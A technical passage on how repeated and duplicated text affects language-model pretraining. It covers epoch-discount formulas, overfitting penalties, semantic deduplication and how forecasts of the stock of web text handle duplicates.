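U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first reading, and R* is a constant that came out at 15.4.

The formula follows from the assumption that each reading is worth a fixed fraction δ less than the one before. The first repeat is then worth (1 − δ) of a fresh reading, the second (1 − δ)², and so on. The values of infinitely many repeats add up to (1 − δ)/δ, which is R*. For small δ, (1 − δ)^R is close to e^(−R/R*), and substituting that into the sum for R repeats gives the formula. An R* of 15.4 means that each reading is worth about 6% less than the one before.

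Four epochs consist of a first reading and three repeats, so the effective data is U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)), or about 3.7 times U. Reading one trillion tokens four times is therefore worth about as much as reading 3.7 trillion tokens once. Sixteen epochs are worth 10.6 times U. As the number of repeats grows, the exponential term goes to zero and the total approaches a ceiling of 16.4 times U.

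U has to count distinct tokens. If it includes copies, the formula values the second copy of a page as new text.

The evidence is strongest for a small number of epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that read 178 billion tokens once. Muennighoff and colleagues also found no significant difference on 19 language tasks for up to about four epochs. Leftover duplicates in C4 don't seem to have affected the results much, since the best number of epochs for a small model was 59 whether or not the team had deduplicated its training text further.

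The ceiling has much weaker support. In some runs, extra epochs raised the loss, which the formula can't represent, and the team left most of those runs out of the fit. They expected better training settings to prevent the rise. The R* value of 15.4 also comes from fitting two discounts together, one for repeated tokens and one for parameters beyond what the amount of text can support. With only the token discount, R* dropped to 2.9, and the fit was only a little worse. An estimate that uses 15.4 without the second discount will be too optimistic about large models trained on little text.

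Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted the same formula to new runs on text from FineWeb, with models of up to a billion parameters and at most 16 epochs. They fitted it once to runs with ordinary settings and once to runs with ten times the usual weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and makes memorization harder. They also refitted the published C4 runs. The table shows the effective data, as a multiple of U, that the formula gives for each value of R*.

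| Runs and fit | R* | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 16 epochs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, published fit | 15.4 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| C4, discount on tokens only | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| C4, refitted in 2026 | 23.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 24.8 |
| FineWeb, ordinary weight decay | 7.8 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| FineWeb, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 15.0 |

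In four of the five fits, four epochs count as 3.5 to 3.8 times U, while the ceilings range from about 4 to 25 times U. A stock estimate that assumes four epochs is therefore much better supported than one that uses the ceiling.

### When more epochs make a model worse

In the 2023 formula, extra epochs can stop helping but never do harm. But real models eventually overfit, memorizing details of their training text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. As they added epochs, the loss fell at first and then rose. A model with 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of epochs.

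Lovelace and colleagues handle this by counting repeated tokens as fresh and adding a penalty to the loss. In the simplest version, the penalty is

P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant. The penalty doubles if the number of repeats doubles, if the model doubles in size or if the amount of distinct text halves. With ordinary weight decay, this version explained 95% of the variation in loss among runs with repeats, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula. With strong weight decay, P fell by about 70% and the gap nearly closed, to 99% against 95%. The 2023 formula is thus a decent description of models whose settings hold overfitting back, and a poor one of models with ordinary settings.

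Both approaches derive the value of a repeated token from a fitted law. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured it more directly. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters on Common Crawl text, some for a single epoch on various amounts of fresh text and others for up to 16 epochs. For each repeated run, they read off the amount of fresh text that gave the same loss in one epoch. The average value of a repeated token is then

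(equivalent fresh tokens − U) ÷ (tokens read − U)

If five epochs on one billion tokens give the same loss as one epoch on three billion, the four billion repeated tokens lowered the loss as much as two billion fresh tokens would have. Each repeated token was therefore worth half a fresh one on average.

In the second epoch, a repeated token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one, which agrees well with the 2023 formula. But the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five epochs when the model read up to 20 tokens per parameter in total, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter, compared with about 25 epochs in the formula. If the average value has fallen to half after five epochs, those five epochs are worth 3 times U, whereas the formula gives 4.5 times U.

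About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single epoch on the same text ended with a higher loss than that single epoch. Valuing each repeated token at some fraction of a new one, between zero and one, cannot produce this result. However, they used no weight decay, so their figures are probably near the pessimistic end.

### Larger models and the same text

Studies seem to disagree about whether larger models tolerate fewer repeats. Chai and Xiong found that they tolerate fewer when the amount of distinct text is fixed, but about the same number when it grows in proportion to model size. With one billion distinct tokens for every model, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to fewer than 4 for one with 2 billion. When every model had 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, the best number stayed between 3.7 and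 4.4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

One ratio, the number of repeats divided by the number of distinct tokens per parameter, accounts for both results. The extra loss from repetition, compared with reading the same number of fresh tokens, rose almost in proportion to this ratio, which also appears in the penalty of Lovelace and colleagues. The ratio stays the same if the model and the text both double, but it doubles if only the model does. Stock estimates deal with something closer to the second case, since models keep growing and the supply of human text hardly does. A multiplier measured on today's models could therefore be too high for later ones.

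Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, built this decline into the 2023 formula by replacing the constant R* with a quantity that falls as the model grows and as the number of distinct tokens per parameter rises. Their fitted constants give an R* of about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 distinct tokens per parameter, which puts the ceiling at 5 times U. For 7 billion parameters, R* would be about 1.5, but this is a long extrapolation because their largest model had 600 million.

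Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend, with repeated tokens holding their value better when the model trained on more tokens per parameter. After eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth nothing or less at 5 tokens per parameter, but 0.65 at 300. They argue that inferring this value from a fitted law magnifies small errors wherever extra text hardly changes the loss. When they tried that method on their own runs, the trend disappeared. Their direct measurements deserve more weight on this point, though they come from even smaller models.

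How much a model gains from distinct text also depends on its size. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. They tuned the number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay for each combination. Extra text lowered the loss more in the large models than in the small ones. The Chinchilla law, the standard formula for single-epoch training, implies that the reduction would be the same at every size, because it adds one term for model size to another for the amount of text.

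Their own law, SoftQ, combines the two terms before raising them to a power:

loss = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The letters other than N and U are fitted constants. The first term inside the brackets dominates in a small model, so more text makes little difference, while the second term dominates in a large model. Xu and colleagues fitted several laws to the runs with 100 to 300 million tokens and used them to predict the results of the runs with 400 million. SoftQ had a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.033 for the 2023 law and 0.031 for Chinchilla.

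SoftQ has no term for the number of epochs, because it describes the loss each model reaches after the best number of epochs for that model. It therefore can't provide a multiplier for four epochs or for ten. Its main implication for a stock estimate is that the value of a given amount of text depends on the size of the model trained on it.

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues recommended spending a fixed amount of computing power on smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs. With 500 million distinct tokens and the same compute, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs beat one with 950 million trained for seven. Lovelace and colleagues traced the older advice to a baseline that the 2023 team had fitted to another group's training runs. When they fitted it to the 2023 team's own runs, the advice reversed. Developers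 who follow the newer advice will train on each text fewer times than the 2023 work suggested.

### Getting more from the same text

Better training methods can make repeated tokens more useful. After their models overfit, Kim and colleagues searched for the best weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs at each model size. For the larger models, the best weight decay was more than 30 times the usual value. With these settings, the loss kept falling as the models grew, but the best number of epochs was still only 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones.

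They gained more by training several models on the same 200 million tokens and averaging their predictions. They estimated the loss this approach would reach with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, and calculated that the ordinary approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. The ordinary approach already included repeated epochs, so this gain is in addition to the gain from simple repetition. Because the estimate extrapolates to infinite computing power from a tiny corpus, it would be rash to use it to multiply a stock of trillions of tokens by five.

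Xu and colleagues also trained a model to predict the next token with random parts of the preceding text hidden. Adding this task to strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

How many times data can usefully be repeated depends partly on batch size, the number of sequences a model processes before each update. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one billion distinct tokens. The best result came after 8 epochs with batches of 512 sequences and after 20 epochs with batches of 64. Smaller batches produce noisier updates, which probably make the text harder to memorize. Cutting the documents into new sequences for every epoch and making two changes to how the model stores its vocabulary raised the best number of epochs to 32.

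Chai and Xiong had estimated that about four epochs was best for a model of similar size trained on the same amount of text. The corpora and model designs were not identical, but most of the difference between 4 and 32 epochs must come from the training method. R* therefore depends on the text, the model and the training method.

The increase in the best number of epochs overstates these improvements. When the best number rose from 20 to 32, the loss fell only from 2.977 to 2.946. Training with small batches is also slow, because the updates have to run one after another. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens could need over 20 years to get close to its best result. Much of the potential benefit of repeating data may therefore be unattainable in practice.

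Small experiments can also mislead developers about how often to repeat a scarce source. If a source makes up 10% of the training text in both a small test and the full run, the full run will repeat it far more often. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes this as one reason results from small tests don't carry over.

### When a few texts recur thousands of times

Nearly all of these experiments repeated every text the same number of times, but in a crawl, many texts occur only once and a few recur thousands of times.

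Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, ran the first systematic experiments on this kind of repetition. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In the main runs, 90% of these tokens were fresh and 10% came from a small set of texts repeated many times. The team kept the 10% share fixed and varied the size of the set, so a smaller set meant more repeats.

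With 0.1% of the data repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did little better than an ordinary model with 340 million. A larger set repeated a few times did little damage, as did a tiny set repeated very many times. The researchers suspect that the damage is worst between these extremes because the model can memorize a set of that size, but only by using a large part of its capacity. The damage peaked at about the point where the model could predict the repeated texts almost perfectly, which supports this explanation.

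Repetition did more damage than the average loss showed. The researchers gave their models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book 11 times in a row and measured how well they predicted it. When repeated texts made up just 3% of the training tokens, some models did no better at this than ordinary models a third of their size. On general text, the same repetition hurt performance no more than shrinking the model by 15% would. The researchers also found damage to induction heads, the parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

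*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. The older study had given every model the same amount of text, which was far too much for the small ones. The new study scaled the amount of text with model size, using 20 tokens per parameter as the standard. It trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on deduplicated educational web pages, again drawing 10% of the training tokens from a repeated set.

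Repetition did the most harm at about 1,400 readings for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. At those points, the smallest model had the same loss as one trained without repeats using 19% less computing power, and the largest had the same loss as one using 33% less. These percentages depend on a curve fitted to only six runs, so the existence of a peak in harm is more certain than its exact height.

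The same peak appeared when the researchers put duplicated examples into a linear regression, a much simpler statistical method, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to language models. Errors in independent examples tend to cancel out, but copies of one example repeat the same error and reinforce it.

The number of readings that did the most harm fell almost in inverse proportion to model size. If that trend continued, the number would be about eight for a model with 7 billion parameters, and plenty of pages in a pooled crawl have that many copies. But at 70 billion parameters the trend gives less than one reading, which is meaningless, so the trend must fail before that size.

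### What an average conceals

Suppose two corpora contain the same number of distinct pages, all equally long. In the first corpus, every page occurs four times. In the second, 97% of the distinct pages occur once and 3% occur 101 times. One pass over either corpus covers the same number of tokens and reads each distinct page four times on average.

By the 2023 formula, the first corpus is worth 3.7 times its distinct text. Applying the formula separately to each group of pages in the second corpus gives less than 1.5 times the distinct text. The pages that occur once contribute 0.97. The others are almost at the formula's maximum of 16.4 times their distinct text, so they contribute 0.03 × 16.4, or 0.49. Each extra reading adds less than the one before, so concentrating the readings on a few pages wastes most of them. This calculation also assumes that the wasted readings do no harm.

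The results of Chudnovsky and colleagues indicate how much that assumption can matter. In the worst case for their largest model, the repeated set was so small that 90.06% of the training tokens were distinct. Each text appeared 1.11 times on average, for which the 2023 formula gives a loss of effective data below 0.1%. Applying the formula separately to the fresh and repeated texts raises the estimated loss to about 9%. In the experiment, the damage was equivalent to losing 33% of the computing power.

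Those percentages are roughly comparable, because when model size and text are in balance, losing a small percentage of the tokens reduces performance about as much as losing the same percentage of the computing power. Leaving out the repeated texts would have meant a loss of only around 10%, so the model would probably have performed better without them.

The problem doesn't show up in the redundant share either. If repeated texts make up 10% of the training tokens, the redundant share is 9.0% when the model reads each text ten times, 9.9% when it reads each 155 times and 9.99% when it reads each 1,400 times. For the largest model, 155 readings did far more damage than ten, although the redundant share was almost the same.

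Uneven repetition is less harmful when texts are repeated only a few times. Chai and Xiong compared two ways of filling a quarter of a training run with repeats. In one, half of the tokens came from texts that the model read twice, and in the other, a third came from texts that it read four times. The loss was only 0.004 bits per byte higher the second way. In a separate test, they drew half of the tokens from texts that the model read eight times. Compared with fresh text, this raised the loss by 0.032 bits per byte for a model with 45 million parameters and by 0.022 for one with 1.2 billion. When the model read those texts only twice, the increase was at most 0.004.

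Estimating effective stock from a crawl that still contains duplicates requires knowing how many texts appear once, twice, and so on. Neither the average number of copies nor the redundant share is enough to work this out. If developers keep one copy of each text and then train for several epochs, every text is repeated equally often, and the results for whole corpora apply.

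## Texts that say the same thing in different words

Methods that compare words can't match an article with its translation, a paraphrase with its original, or the hundredth report of a football match with the first. These texts remain after deduplication, and a count of distinct tokens includes them in full. Deciding how much they should count is harder than it is for copies, because a model may still learn something from a second account of the same thing, and how much may depend on the model.

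### Comparing meanings

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they share few words. Each list defines a direction in space. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, used embeddings to remove duplicates from very large collections. Their program computes an embedding for each document, sorts the embeddings into regions and compares pairs only within a region. With the 11,000 regions they used for C4, this cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about 11,000 if each region holds the same number of documents. The program treats pairs above a chosen cosine similarity as duplicates and keeps one document from each group of duplicates.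 NVIDIA offers the same procedure in its data-preparation software.

Abbas and colleagues distinguish semantic duplicates, which contain largely the same information, from semantically redundant items, which only overlap in content, such as photographs of two golden retrievers in different parks. In C4, a strict similarity threshold found template pages with a changed name or place. A looser threshold also grouped advertisements for Nike shoes that shared no template. The hundredth report on the same match is probably semantically redundant rather than a duplicate, since it may add a quotation or an opinion. But similarity falls gradually from duplicates to redundant items, so any threshold between them is arbitrary.

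Removing 20% of C4 in this way gave a model with 125 million parameters about the same performance as removing 4% with an ordinary search for near-duplicates. On one of two test sets, a model trained on the remaining 80% needed 95% as many training steps to match a model trained on all of C4, so it had to repeat text equal to 15% of the original corpus. The removed text was therefore about three quarters as useful as the same amount of repeated text. Since repeating text once is nearly as useful as adding new text, most of the removed text was still useful to a model of that size.

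### How much a semantic search removes

The largest measurement comes from the *CuraWeb* corpus. After MinHash had reduced 23.29 billion English documents to 7.97 billion, Li and colleagues used embeddings to find documents with similar meanings and removed another 19.4% of those remaining. The documents removed in this second step were only 6.7% of the original 23.29 billion, so literal repetition was by far the larger problem.

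Many of the semantic matches were wrong. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check pairs of matched documents, it rejected 37.5% of those with similarity between 0.99 and 1.00 and 85% of those between 0.90 and 0.92. Specialised documents often get similar embeddings because they share so much terminology. The team therefore required several matches before removing a document. Each match above 0.99 counted for eight points, and a document needed ten points to be removed. This lowered the error rate to between 22% and 44%, depending on the level of similarity. If those rates apply to the removed documents, genuine semantic duplicates made up 11% to 15% of the 7.97 billion, not counting any the search missed.

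Some false matches may be acceptable in a training corpus. Models with 3 billion parameters did worse when Li and colleagues left out the semantic deduplication step. But removing pages can also raise scores by improving the mix of text, as in FineWeb, even if those pages were not duplicates.

Cosine thresholds are even harder to compare than Jaccard thresholds. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3 for reworded test problems. Between 60% and 85% of their matches above a cosine similarity of 0.8 were real duplicates, a higher share than Li and colleagues found at 0.92. But the two studies used different embedding models, and Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues counted any text that set the same task or a more general one as a duplicate. A MinHash search combined with a test for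 shared word sequences caught fewer than one in a thousand of these duplicates.

A removal rate that combines literal and reworded duplicates can also mislead. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) reports that MinHash and SemDeDup together removed about 80% of the manufacturing pages selected from FineWeb, but most of the removed pages could be literal copies, because FineWeb includes many pages that were crawled more than once.

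### When a translation acts like a copy

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) that whether two texts are duplicates depends on the model as well as the texts. A model learns from a document through a gradient, which lists how much and in which direction to adjust each parameter to predict that document better. If two documents have gradients in the same direction, training on the second largely repeats the effect of training on the first.

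Researchers took 1,000 pages from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a version of FineWeb-Edu without near-duplicates, and translated them into Chinese, French and German. They also made altered English versions, for example by deleting 5% of the words or capitalizing every other letter. Then they compared each page's gradient with those of its altered versions and of unrelated English pages.

In weak models, the gradients of a page and its translation were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English pages, because language affected the gradients more than content did. In stronger models, the page and its translation consistently had more similar gradients than the unrelated pages. The same change happened during training, and larger models needed fewer steps to reach the same point. This is good evidence of a trend, but two gradients can be more similar than those of unrelated pages and still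 be far from identical.

Stronger models also train on more text, which makes each document more likely to have a close match. To measure this, Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for all 192 million documents in FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million, and found each document's nearest neighbour in the sample. If documents filled a space of d dimensions evenly, the gap to the nearest neighbour (1 minus the cosine similarity) would shrink in proportion to N^(−2/d), where N is the number of documents, so each tenfold increase in N would reduce the gap by the same percentage.

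In samples of up to about a million documents, the gap followed a power law of this kind. Above ten million, it shrank much faster. In Recycling-the-Web, a corpus of 44 million documents written by language models, the gap departed from the power law at about a tenth of the sample size.

Part of this pattern must come from the sampling. Suppose that 10% of the 192 million documents have exactly one semantic duplicate. A sample of one million would include a given document's duplicate only 0.5% of the time, so 0.05% of the sampled documents would have a duplicate in the sample. In a sample of 100 million, 5.2% would. The average gap would therefore drop sharply as the sample approached the whole collection, even if duplicates were no more common in larger corpora. The synthetic corpus is less than a quarter as large, so from sampling alone its gap would drop at about a quarter of the sample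 size. The rest of the tenfold difference may well reflect less varied text in the synthetic corpus.

Texts with similar embeddings are also not necessarily duplicates. Kazdan and colleagues used EmbeddingGemma-300m, the model that produced the false matches in *CuraWeb*, and acknowledge that its embeddings are imperfect.

### Training on a limited pool

To find out how such duplicates affect a model, Kazdan and colleagues used exact repeats as a worst case, because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to treat translations as similar. They drew training text at random, with replacement, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. The models had 34 to 344 million parameters, and larger models were trained on proportionally more text.

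Small models did almost as well on a limited pool of text as on text with hardly any repeats, but the gap grew with model size. A developer who tested a limited corpus only on small models would therefore overestimate how well a full-sized model would do with it.

The larger models also repeated their text more often. With about 1,000 tokens per document and the standard 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model would train on each document in the smallest pool about seven times and the largest about 70 times. Part of the larger models' greater loss could therefore be the usual effect of repeating a fixed amount of text, which Chai and Xiong also found to be stronger in larger models.

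Kazdan and colleagues report that the ratio of documents read to documents in the pool did not by itself predict the worst losses. They take this as support for the idea that stronger models are more sensitive to meaning. But at any point in training, two exact copies of a document have identical gradients in a model of any size, so this experiment can't test that idea. Larger models may instead memorize repeated text more readily.

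### Counting independent documents

The paper expresses its argument in two formulas. One gives the effective number of different meanings in a collection:

K_eff = 1/Σw²

Here w is the share of documents with a particular meaning, and Σ adds up w² over all meanings. The sum is the probability that two documents drawn at random have the same meaning. With one million equally common meanings, this probability is one in a million, so K_eff is one million.

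The other formula gives the number of independent documents to which a training run is equivalent:

n_eff = n/(1 + ρ(n − 1)/K_eff)

The model is trained on n documents, and n_eff is the number of unrelated documents whose average gradient would be equally reliable. The parameter ρ is the share of the differences between documents' gradients that comes from meaning rather than wording. It ranges from 0, where a reworded text is independent of the original, to 1, where it is equivalent to an exact copy. On average, each document has the same meaning as (n − 1)/K_eff others, each of which counts as a fraction ρ of a copy.

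If the model is trained on as many documents as there are effective meanings, then n = K_eff and the formula reduces to about n/(1 + ρ). About 91% of the documents then count as independent when ρ = 0.1, and 67% when ρ = 0.5.

| Documents read | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of K_eff | 99% | 95% | 91% |
| K_eff | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| Ten times K_eff | 50% | 17% | 9% |
| Upper limit of n_eff | 10 × K_eff | 2 × K_eff | K_eff |

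However much text a model is trained on, the effective number of independent documents, n_eff, never exceeds K_eff/ρ. This limit falls as ρ rises, and ρ is higher for stronger models, so a stronger model gets fewer independent documents from the same collection.

These percentages do not measure how useful the text is for training. Averaging two identical gradients adds no information, but training on a text a second time is almost as useful as the first. The formula describes a single moment in training, whereas by the second pass the model has changed and can still learn from the text. Semantic duplicates should therefore do little harm until many texts have the same meaning.

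K_eff is also a poor count of distinct texts when a few meanings dominate. Suppose that 100,000 of a million documents are versions of one notice and the other 900,000 all differ. The notice alone reduces K_eff to about 100, and with ρ = 0.5, n_eff is about 200. A data stock should therefore not be multiplied by n_eff/n while it contains such clusters.

Since it isn't possible to list every meaning in a real corpus, Kazdan and colleagues estimate K_eff from nearest neighbours. They take a sample of N documents and calculate M, the average cosine similarity of each document to its nearest neighbour. They also need m₀, the average they would expect if no two documents shared a meaning, and m₊, the typical similarity of two that do. The share of documents with a partner in the sample is then

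q = (M − m₀)/(m₊ − m₀)

and K_eff is (N − 1)/(−ln(1 − q)).

The estimate worked well for exact repeats, where m₊ is 1. The team fitted a law in which the relative increase in loss is a × C^β × K_eff^(−γ), where C is computing power, K_eff is the estimated size of the pool, and a, β and γ are constants. Its predictions were off by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.77% when the team used the true size of the pool.

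For reworded text, m₊ has to come from known pairs, such as translations, and its value affects K_eff. For example, if a sample of 100,000 documents has M = 0.73 and m₀ = 0.70, K_eff is about 950,000 with m₊ = 1 and about 615,000 with m₊ = 0.9.

### What a second wording can teach

Some developers produce semantic duplicates on purpose. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on C4 together with rewritten versions of its pages. These models predicted the varied texts of The Pile better than models trained on C4 alone for twice as long.

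*Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024) also tested the rewritten text by itself. Models trained only on rewritten C4 pages scored 1.8 to 5.5 percentage points below a model trained on the originals, while those trained on an equal mix of originals and rewritten pages scored up to 1.7 points above it. Some of this gain may come from the rewriting model, which can tidy up a bad page or turn it into questions and answers like those in the tests.

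Lightly edited copies of a passage add to memorization almost as much as exact copies do, but the effect fades as more of the wording changes. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) put ten versions of a 100-token passage into each of 100 books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. They measured how reliably a test could tell these passages from ones the model had never read, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 for ten identical copies and 0.87 when four tokens were replaced in every copy but one. With 32 tokens replaced, it dropped to 0.68, not far above the 0.59 for a single copy.

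The evidence is mixed on whether reworded copies help a model learn to solve problems as much as verbatim copies do. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on copies of half the problems in a benchmark. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, verbatim and reworded copies both raised accuracy by about 20 points, on the copied problems and on the others. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, verbatim copies raised accuracy on the copied problems by 17 points, while reworded copies raised it by only 2. On the other half of MBPP, verbatim copies raised accuracy by 9 points and reworded copies by 7.

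Rewording repeated text doesn't help a model much if the change is superficial. Chai and Xiong split repeated text into different tokens without changing the words, which helped only when the text was heavily repeated. A translation helps far more, because the model also learns the other language from it.

### A stock that depends on the model

If ρ rises with a model's ability, the number of distinct texts on the web depends on the model as well as on the pages. When n = K_eff, a rise in ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the number of independent documents by 27%, even if no page changes. An estimate of the unique stock would then hold only for models of a certain ability, and one measured with today's models would be too high for later, more capable ones.

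The training value of the stock may fall by less, or not at all. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, extra text lowered the loss more in large models than in small ones. A stronger model might find more overlap between documents and still learn more from each one.

There is too little evidence to put a number on the effect of semantic duplicates. Kazdan and colleagues did not need a separate value of ρ for their loss law, because the exponent β includes its growth. Nobody has measured K_eff for the web as a whole. For now, it makes more sense to count tokens after removing literal copies and to treat semantic duplicates as a separate uncertainty. The 11% to 15% from *CuraWeb* gives a rough idea of the size of that uncertainty for English documents, but it leaves out translations, which could matter a good deal in a multilingual stock.

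## How published projections treat duplicates

The best-known forecast of when human text will run out comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. Neither this forecast nor its main alternatives subtract a measured share of duplicate web text. Whether that makes them too high, and by how much, depends on what each one counted. A count of distinct addresses already leaves out repeat visits, and a search engine's index also leaves out some other copies.

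The paper behind Epoch's forecast has two versions. In the 2022 version, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up high-quality text by about 2024 and ordinary text between 2030 and 2050. In the 2024 version, they replaced these dates with a single range of 2026 to 2032, with a median of 2028.

### Half the addresses, half the text

The 2022 version estimated the stock of ordinary text in five ways and combined the results. Three start from what people say or write: recorded speech, the output of all internet users, and uploads to YouTube, Twitter and blogs. The other two start from web pages. Repeat visits by a crawler can't inflate the first three estimates, though reposts can.

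One estimate by Villalobos and colleagues uses the size of Common Crawl's monthly snapshots, each of which held 5 to 10 terabytes of compressed text. About half of the web addresses in a snapshot were new to the archive, so the researchers assumed that half of the text was new as well. This gave 8 to 44 trillion new words a year and a total stock of about 96 trillion words, or 120 trillion tokens.

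The assumption accounts for repeat visits to the same address but not for other kinds of copies. If the crawler finds an agency report on fifty newspaper sites for the first time, all fifty count as new text. The assumption also leaves out new text that appears at an old address, such as a newspaper's front page. Copies at new addresses probably cause the larger error. The developers of Olmo 3 searched for exact copies within single snapshots and found that 24% of the pages were surplus.

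The assumption that half the pages in each crawl are new is also out of date. In the February 2025 crawl, about 1 billion of the 2.6 billion pages were new, or 38% (Allison, 2025, *CC as % of the web?*). In August 2026, about a third of the addresses were new. Applying the old assumption to the August crawl would overstate the amount of new text by about 50%, even if no two addresses shared any text.

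Allison asked what share of the open web Common Crawl covers. One reply put it at zero to several decimal places because the open web is now unbounded. That is fair, since a website's software can keep generating pages as long as a crawler requests them. An estimate of the stock of web text therefore needs a rule for which pages to include.

For the last of the five estimates, Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the tens of billions of websites in a search engine's index by 500 to 50,000 words each, without correcting for duplicates. A correction would barely have changed the result, because the assumed length alone varies by a factor of 100.

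### What "unique web pages" means

The 2024 version kept the idea of the index and measured it more carefully. Its main formula is

raw stock = unique web pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

Multiplying 250 billion pages by 7,000 bytes per page and dividing by 4 bytes per token gives about 438 trillion tokens. The published figure is higher, at about 510 trillion with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion, because it is the median of a simulation that varied the uncertain inputs.

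"Unique" could mean that pages have distinct addresses or distinct texts. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl has 75 billion unique URLs and 130 trillion tokens. Multiplying 75 billion by 7,000 and dividing by 4 gives 131 trillion, so they seem to mean distinct addresses and to have counted each one as a full page of text.

This is still much better than counting captures. Common Crawl advertises an archive of over 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion new ones each month. "New" can't mean new addresses here, because the August 2026 snapshot had only 2.14 billion pages, 0.7 billion of them at new addresses. Putting 300 billion into the formula would give 525 trillion tokens, about the same as Epoch's estimate for the entire indexed web. Even the lower count of 194.9 billion captures would give 341 trillion. A reader could easily mistake either number for independent support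 of Epoch's estimate, when most of it would come from repeat visits.

The raw pool behind *DataComp-LM* contains about 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl snapshots before 2023. People sometimes mistakenly quote that figure as the amount of text in the archive, even though the pool was not deduplicated.

### Sizing the index from search results

Google doesn't publish the size of its index, so Villalobos and colleagues adapted a method that van den Bosch and colleagues described in 2016. They measured what share of RefinedWeb pages contain each of 100 words, then looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word occurs on one RefinedWeb page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should have about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

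The method counts any copies of ordinary pages that Google keeps in its index, because they raise the number of results. It gives little weight to blank pages and login forms, which contain few of the chosen words. This is helpful when estimating the amount of text.

It is hard to say how many copies the index contains. Google had already removed 25% to 30% of its pages as exact duplicates before Henzinger tested her algorithms on the rest, and it presumably still merges many such pages. But Afanasyev and colleagues found that search engines often counted a page twice, once with "www" in its address and once without. Reprinted articles and template pages probably stay in the index if their wording differs at all. The figure of 250 billion is therefore probably between the number of addresses and the number of distinct texts. Subtracting the full share of duplicates found in a crawl would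 remove too much, because Google had already left out some of those copies.

Villalobos and colleagues took their result counts from Google's API, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page does for the same words. Using the search page's counts would have halved the estimate, as would discounting half of the index as duplicates.

One clear advantage of an index over an archive is that copies from past visits don't pile up, because when a page disappears or moves, its old address eventually drops out. Google's index has fluctuated over the past decade without steady growth. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that new pages may roughly make up for broken links, which most studies put at 2% to 16% a year, or that Google keeps the index within a fixed size for its own reasons.

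The formula's assumed page length of 7,000 bytes may also include boilerplate, such as menus and notices, that recurs across a site. In a sample of 1,000 RefinedWeb pages, the average length was about 2,700 characters. Some of the gap comes from scripts such as Cyrillic and Chinese, which need two or three bytes per character. But RefinedWeb keeps only the main text of a page, so much of the rest is probably boilerplate.

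Boilerplate could also inflate the estimated number of pages. A longer page is more likely to contain any given word, so if Google matches words in menus and footers, it will return more results than the frequencies in RefinedWeb would predict. The boilerplate would then count twice, in both the number of pages and their length.

### A quality share with two different bases

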